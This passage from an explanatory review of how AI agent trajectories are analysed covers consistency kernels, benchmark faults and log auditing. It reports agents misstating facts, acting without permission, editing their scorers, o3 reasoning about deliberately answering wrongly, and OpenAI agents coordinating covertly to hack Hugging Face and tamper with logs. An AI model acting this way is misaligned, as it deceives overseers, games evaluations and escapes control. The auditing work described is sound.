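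The choice of kernel determines which differences between sequences count. One kernel, $e^{-\gamma\,\text{JSD}}$, uses only the frequencies of the actions, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls as those frequencies diverge. The other sums $e^{-\lambda c}$ over every way of aligning two sequences, where $c$ is the number of edits an alignment needs. When $\lambda$ is large, the alignments with the fewest edits contribute most of the sum, so the kernel behaves like edit distance. Raj and colleagues don't use edit distance directly because it may not meet the conditions for a kernel.

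Suppose an agent always reads, edits and tests on the original task, and always reads, tests and edits on the reworded one. The frequency kernel gives an MMD of zero, while the order kernel gives a positive value. This combination means only the order changed, which the paper calls ordering drift. If the agent uses different actions (composition drift), both kernels give a positive value, because replacing an action also adds to the edit distance used by the order kernel.

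Raj and colleagues tested two agents, Codex with GPT-5-mini and OpenHands with Kimi K2, on three benchmarks. They changed each task in ways meant to leave its substance alone. These are some of the resulting similarities, which use the simpler frequency and order scores instead of MMD:

| Benchmark | Change | Agent | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug report moved to an issue tracker | Codex | 0.970 | 0.584 |
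| SWE-bench Verified | Bug report moved to an issue tracker | OpenHands | 0.931 | 0.549 |
| Spider2-DBT (transforming data) | Altered column names or dates | Codex | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Spider2-DBT (transforming data) | Altered column names or dates | OpenHands | 0.83–0.86 | 0.43 |
| BFCL (calling tools) | Answer in XML instead of JSON | OpenHands | 0.601 | 0.571 |

Raj and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly kept the same tools but changed the order, except in the last row, where the whole strategy broke down. The evidence for Codex on Spider2-DBT is weak because almost all its actions have the same label, "run a command". When all actions have the same label, the frequency score is always 1, and the order score is the length of the shorter run divided by the length of the longer. Two runs of 26 and 40 commands would get an order score of 0.65, about what Codex got, whatever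 the commands did.

Some of the changes also call for different behaviour. An agent that has to fetch the bug report from an issue tracker should take extra steps at the start. In one of the paper's BFCL examples, translation turned a request for maroon into a request for burgundy, which changed the correct answer.

When OpenHands with Kimi K2 answered in XML, its success rate fell to 0.1%. Raj and colleagues blame badly formed XML, but in the failed run they print, the agent keeps calling a file editor without a required parameter until time runs out. When it answered in JSON, it wrote the file with a simple command instead. At least in that run, the problem was its use of the editor, and an auditor could find it only by reading the log.

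### The same game in a different form

A game makes it easier to change the presentation without changing the task. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe brings more points and faster progress, but the winner of the race may lose everything, and that risk grows with its share of Unsafe choices.

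In one experiment, players in half of the 60 races received a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice, which they could have calculated from the rules. Only two of 60 first-round choices (3.3%) changed, but the overall share of Unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. Most of the differences appeared after players had seen the results of earlier rounds.

The increase is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (48.0–55.9% and 51.2–67.9%). It may also come from a few early changes that spread, since each choice alters the situation both players face next. To separate direct effects on choices from this feedback, Pham and colleagues ran another experiment that presented the game as different stories. They let some races play out, and they also asked agents to choose again in fixed situations recorded from earlier races. The largest difference between a story and the plain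 version was 34.0 percentage points in full races and 16.7 in the fixed situations. The story therefore affected choices directly, and feedback probably made the effect larger.

In the same experiment, the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe. Six comparisons between a story and the plain version showed a difference when P meant Safe, but none of them did when Q meant Safe, although the game was identical.

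The model may be this sensitive because it fails to follow the game, rather than because it is irrational. In a separate comprehension test, it updated the state of the race correctly only 12.5% of the time and scored the end of the race correctly 17.2% of the time. Pham and colleagues therefore don't treat its choices as a strategy. The card raises a similar doubt, because a player that can't do the arithmetic has good reason to choose differently once someone else does it.

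### Bias, variance and "The Hot Mess of AI"

When an agent fails, it may fail in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual results vary around that average. On SWE-bench, a result is the list of tests that the agent's code passes. If the agent passes a test with probability $p$, the error for that test is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$.

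Suppose one hidden test checks the ASCII validator from the username example and another checks the Unicode validator. Agent A always repairs only the ASCII validator, while Agent B repairs each validator in half its runs.

| | ASCII test passed | Unicode test passed | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

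Both agents have the same average error, but running agent B again may produce a full repair, while agent A will never produce one.

"Incoherence" here concerns only results, so its meaning is narrower than in the rest of trajectory analysis. An agent that reaches the same repair by two completely different routes has zero variance, while an agent that follows a sound plan every time but sometimes makes a typing error in the last edit has high variance.

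Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 samples per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher for tasks on which models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those tasks are also harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same SWE-bench task. Runs with more actions than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than the other runs, although both groups passed about the same share of tests.

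This controls for difficulty but doesn't show that long runs *cause* inconsistent results, because a mistake can also make a run longer. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that longer runs are at least partly a result of mistakes.

Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that last trend is noisy. In an artificial task where models imitated an optimisation procedure, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger. Neither experiment involved agents using tools, so the effect of size on action sequences remains an open question.

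The SWE-bench formula can also distort comparisons between agents of different ability, because error-incoherence can't exceed the average share of tests passed. An agent that passes 10% of tests can score at most 0.1, while one that passes 90% can score up to 0.9. A better agent may therefore look more incoherent just because it passes more tests.

Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems on hard tasks will fail more like industrial accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results suggest that inconsistent failure is important, but bias isn't evidence of a wrong goal. Agent A, for example, may never have noticed the second validator.

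### When is variation a fault?

Many tasks have several good solutions. In the username example, which validator the agent repairs first doesn't matter. Yagubyan's agents varied most on vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which can reasonably be interpreted in different ways. Agreement between their arguments was 0.52 on these requests, compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks.

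Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways. They also acknowledge that repeating the same sequence of actions may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and say that evaluators can leave this kind of consistency out of the overall consistency score for such tasks. When someone has to audit the process, an unpredictable sequence of actions is a drawback even if every run succeeds.

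Raj and colleagues propose sorting the runs of a task into groups that represent different strategies, then measuring consistency within each group. An agent that always follows one of two good strategies would then score well. When they tried the sorting, their labels recorded too little about each action, because two calls to the same tool looked identical even if only one set an optional parameter. Grouping also doesn't show whether a strategy is good.

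Ma and colleagues found shopping tasks on which the agent made nearly the same choices in every run and failed each time. In most shopping runs, the agent searches, clicks on a product, chooses options and buys, whether or not it is the right product. Their score separated successes from failures much less well on shopping tasks, with AUROCs between 0.636 and 0.718.

Variation matters most when it affects a step the task requires. If an agent checks a customer's identity before a refund in only seven runs out of ten, it made an error in the other three, even if all ten customers were genuine. An auditor can find these errors by calculating how often the check comes before the refund, whereas an average similarity score over whole runs would mix them with harmless differences in the order of lookups.

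## What do action sequences reveal that outcome scores hide?

An outcome score can hide a rule violation, a specific weakness, a faulty test or a problem shared by many runs. Before analyzing trajectories, an evaluator should ask whether a better outcome test would catch the same problem, since checking an end state takes less work. A better test often would, but only after someone has read the logs and learned what to check.

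### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can reach the right final state by improper means. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success and measured how common it is in τ-bench. Three models did the airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then read every transcript, along with the policy and the expected answer, and judged each run on six points:

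- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether its statements about the policy were correct
- whether it had done what it told the customer it had done
- whether the facts it reported matched what its tools returned
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

A success that fails on any of these points counts as corrupt.

| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Success without a violation | Corrupt share of successes |
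|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral has a higher success rate than Kimi, but a lower one once corrupt successes are excluded. In either domain, no model completed more than 24% of the tasks in all four runs without a violation.

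Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on 124. Few of the judge's flags were therefore false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it misses. GPT-5 was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so an independent judge would make the comparison between models more convincing.

In one of the flagged runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but handed the case to a human with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run scored 1 because the agent had made the lookup and left the database unchanged. A better outcome test could catch this error by checking the summary.

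In another run, a customer wanted his refund on a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate, so the agent used his gift card without asking him. The benchmark's expected answer specified that gift card, so the final database was correct. No check of the end state can catch this error, because the agent's mistake was acting before it had permission.

An auditor who looked only at action types would miss most corrupt successes. The judge found that the agent's conduct broke policy in only 50 of the 131 airline cases, and some of those were merely improper offers. Most of the other violations were false statements, which an auditor can find only by comparing the agent's messages with the policy and the tool results. The method also treats all violations alike. One agent charged $209 after the customer had agreed to $69, while another left out an exception when it explained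 a rule, and both runs count as corrupt. Still, a corrupt success breaks an explicit rule, so the label is easier to defend than the Lucky Pass label, which depends on a cutoff.

Benchmark designers can build some of these rules into the test. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) has 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the agent's reply, its actions and their order, and the final records. An agent succeeds at a task only if it passes every check. Grading only the reply overstated this success rate by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems.

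A better outcome test might have closed much of that gap. Checking the actions turned 45 to 50 of the 555 tasks from apparent successes into failures, but Banerjee and colleagues did this before checking the final records. A check of the records would also catch an agent that claims to have issued a refund but hasn't. The gap may also be somewhat inflated, because tasks with no check on the reply automatically pass the reply-only stage.

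In one run, an agent completed a $15.50 checkout twice. The checks on its reply, its required actions and their order all passed, because the required purchase had taken place. Only the end state showed the error, with the customer's loyalty balance at 310 points instead of 155. An audit of actions has to look for extra actions as well as missing ones.

An agent can also avoid every forbidden action and still fail other checks, for example because it does too little. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the sixteen systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%.

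### Equal scores, different weaknesses

Two agents can fail equally often for different reasons. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites on formal models, which let them record what each click achieved, such as opening an item's page or applying a filter. In each of the 1,800 tasks, an agent must find the one correct item and then do something with it, such as add it to a shopping cart.

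This splits success into two parts. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its final action was the correct one. Execution is the success rate among the runs in which exploration succeeded. Three small agents had similar success rates:

| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
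| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |

Fara takes about half as many steps as UI-TARS. UI-TARS finds the correct item more often than GUI-Owl but has a lower execution rate after finding it. That comparison may be misleading, because each agent's execution rate covers only the tasks on which it found the item. If GUI-Owl found the item mainly on easier tasks, that could explain its higher rate.

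The three agents' shared weakness in exploration also matters more than their differences. Perfect exploration would raise their success rates to between 74% and 79% with no change in execution, while perfect execution alone would leave each agent succeeding on only about half the tasks or fewer.

To find out where runs go wrong, Chung and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of the same task and located the last state that both had visited. The first difference between two runs isn't necessarily the mistake, since an agent can take a detour and recover. The failed run continued too long if only the successful run finished at the last shared state, and stopped too early if only the failed run did. Otherwise, it took a wrong turn. Opening the wrong item was the most common wrong turn for every agent, but 31% of GUI-Owl's wrong turns involved a filter, while Fara and UI-TARS went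 back to searching in about 30% of theirs.

A more detailed outcome test would capture some of this. In one task, the agent had to find a colleague's message and react to it with a fire emoji. Fara never found the message, while GUI-Owl found it but chose the wrong emoji. A score with partial credit could tell these two runs apart because their final states differ. It would not show the difference between an agent that never opened the right page and one that opened it and moved on.

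Breaking scores down by task type can sometimes reveal differences between agents without examining their trajectories. In Banerjee and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tied at 64.32% overall, but GPT-4.1 Nano passed more of the retail tasks (81.1% versus 73.7%) and fewer of the customer-support tasks (32.0% versus 41.6%).

Kirgis and colleagues needed logs to learn why agents failed in τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally reliable on the airline tasks. But on 13 tasks in which the customer pushes for an exception to the policy, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. If the benchmark had more such customers, the scores would reflect this difference.

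Similar scores can also hide different amounts of work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 desktop tasks into subgoals that an agent must complete in order. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every possible subgoal in 76.4% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.8%, but Sonnet 5 took 9.9 steps per completed subgoal and Sol only 4.9. Sol still cost more, at $9.56 per task compared with $2.47 for Sonnet 5, so an auditor should report steps and costs separately. In another run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. A step count alone would not show that those steps were irrelevant.

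### Faults in the test

An agent can score low because the benchmark's tasks are faulty. To find the faulty airline tasks in τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then read logs of failed runs and judged whether the agent was at fault, and the researchers checked each task themselves. Of the 25 faulty tasks, nine had expected answers that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the scoring. After the researchers removed these tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

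Most of that rise would occur whether or not the removed tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that agents solved those tasks consistently only about 1.6% of the time, and removing the half of a benchmark that nobody solves doubles the average. The case for removing them therefore depends on the researchers' reading. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among these 25, which is good support for that reading. Of the two language models, one flagged 33 tasks, including 9 that the researchers considered sound, and the other flagged 35, including 12.

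Kirgis and colleagues also collected cases from other benchmarks in which logs showed that a score was too high or too low. The last column lists a suggested remedy for each.

| What the logs showed | Effect on the score | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agents found published answers on the web | Too high | Block those pages or write new tasks |
| Coding agents looked up a later version of the project | Too high | Remove the later versions |
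| Agents changed the code that scored them | Too high | Keep the scoring out of their reach |
| The environment lacked some Python packages | About 10% too low | Install them |
| The scoring rejected numbers that were close enough | 17% too low for Claude Opus 4.5 | Accept a wider range |
| Models refused to do cybersecurity tasks | Too low as a measure of ability | Count refusals separately |

All these remedies improve the outcome test, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks don't remove the need for log analysis, because designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The table supports their argument, since each remedy is obvious only after someone knows about the problem.

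A faulty test can also reward an agent by accident. In one of Cao and colleagues' airline runs, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a simulated customer's ticket and offered her a new booking instead. She accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. The agent scored 1 because the database was unchanged. It would have scored 0 if it had made the booking she wanted. A test that checked only the original ticket would have avoided this problem.

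Better scoring has limits, however. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because a high score might count against it. A deliberate error can look the same as an honest one in both the outcome and the actions, so only the written reasoning revealed the intent. Other problems can be found without the trajectory. Project maintainers would reject nearly half of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests, and a reviewer can judge whether a repair is acceptable by reading the code.

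### Problems shared by many runs

Some problems look harmless in any single run. Dar describes five such problems that users of the Taxi system found in real work by clustering steps from many runs. They include the broken search tool and the boundary violation mentioned earlier.

| Problem | What the runs had in common | Would an outcome test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken search tool | Valid searches came back empty, and agents worked around them | Probably not, because many tasks still succeeded |
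| Boundary violation | Agents investigated material outside the limits set by the user | Not if it checks only whether the task is complete |
| Repeated lookup | Every run rediscovered the same unchanging fact about the infrastructure | No, because each lookup was cheap and no run failed |
| Missing program | Agents tried a tool that nobody had installed, retried and gave up | Only if giving up lowered the success rate |
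| Expired credential | Many runs failed to log in to the same service | It might show the failures, but not their common cause |

At least three of the five problems are faults in the environment, not in the agents' planning. They are also anecdotes. Dar doesn't report how many clusters users had to look through to find them, so they show that the method can find such problems, but not how efficiently.

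In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Three investigators working for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

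The scale of this cooperation was visible only across many runs. The journalist Harsh Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. In a sample of 30 runs, nine agents received assignments that traced back to it.

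The agents' first aim was to get invalid solutions past the automatic scorer. A better scorer would have rejected these solutions, but it wouldn't have shown that agents in supposedly separate runs were working together. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title as the report, so an audit needs records that the agents cannot alter.

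### How counts and reading work together

Nobody can read every step of thousands of long runs, and a count alone rarely shows why it is high or low. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends using simple counts to choose which runs to read. A success with suspiciously few steps may have involved a shortcut. A run that came close to its step limit may point to a broken tool. Tasks whose results vary a lot between attempts are also worth checking.

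In their own example, Dubois and colleagues saw unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking exercises. They read some of the low-scoring runs and found that the model had sometimes refused to take a step it called too dangerous, which explained the low scores. They then searched all the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but more reading showed that it had missed others with different wording.

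An unusual run isn't necessarily a bad one. For each model that judged security warnings, Dar picked out the runs with the least probable transitions. Most of them ended with the model correctly dismissing a warning about code that was not in real use. Runs that hit the 20-step limit were more informative. Searches for where a function or variable is defined were two to three times as common in them as usual, which suggested improving the search tool rather than the models. A sequence of actions also doesn't show errors of judgement, which can only be found by reading the runs.

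How carefully an auditor must check the results depends on the question. An auditor looking for an agent that deleted a database can check every alarm by hand, so the main danger is missing a case. False alarms also matter when estimating how common a behaviour is. Kirgis and colleagues also advise comparing how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs, because cheating that occurs only in failed runs doesn't inflate the score.

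Many evaluators now leave most of the reading to language models, which judge results better than they judge progress. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol's labels with human labels on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement. The model scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to a second human reader's 97.6, but only 74.7 on whether a step made progress, where the human scored 94.1. This gap matters when reading a trajectory for signs of planning, because the reader needs to know whether the steps made progress.

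The model that reads the logs may also be untrustworthy. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the logs, even though it was one of the models that had taken part in the hacking, because they didn't have time to go through them by hand. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any. Evaluators can at least have people read a random sample of runs, including some that the model did not flag.
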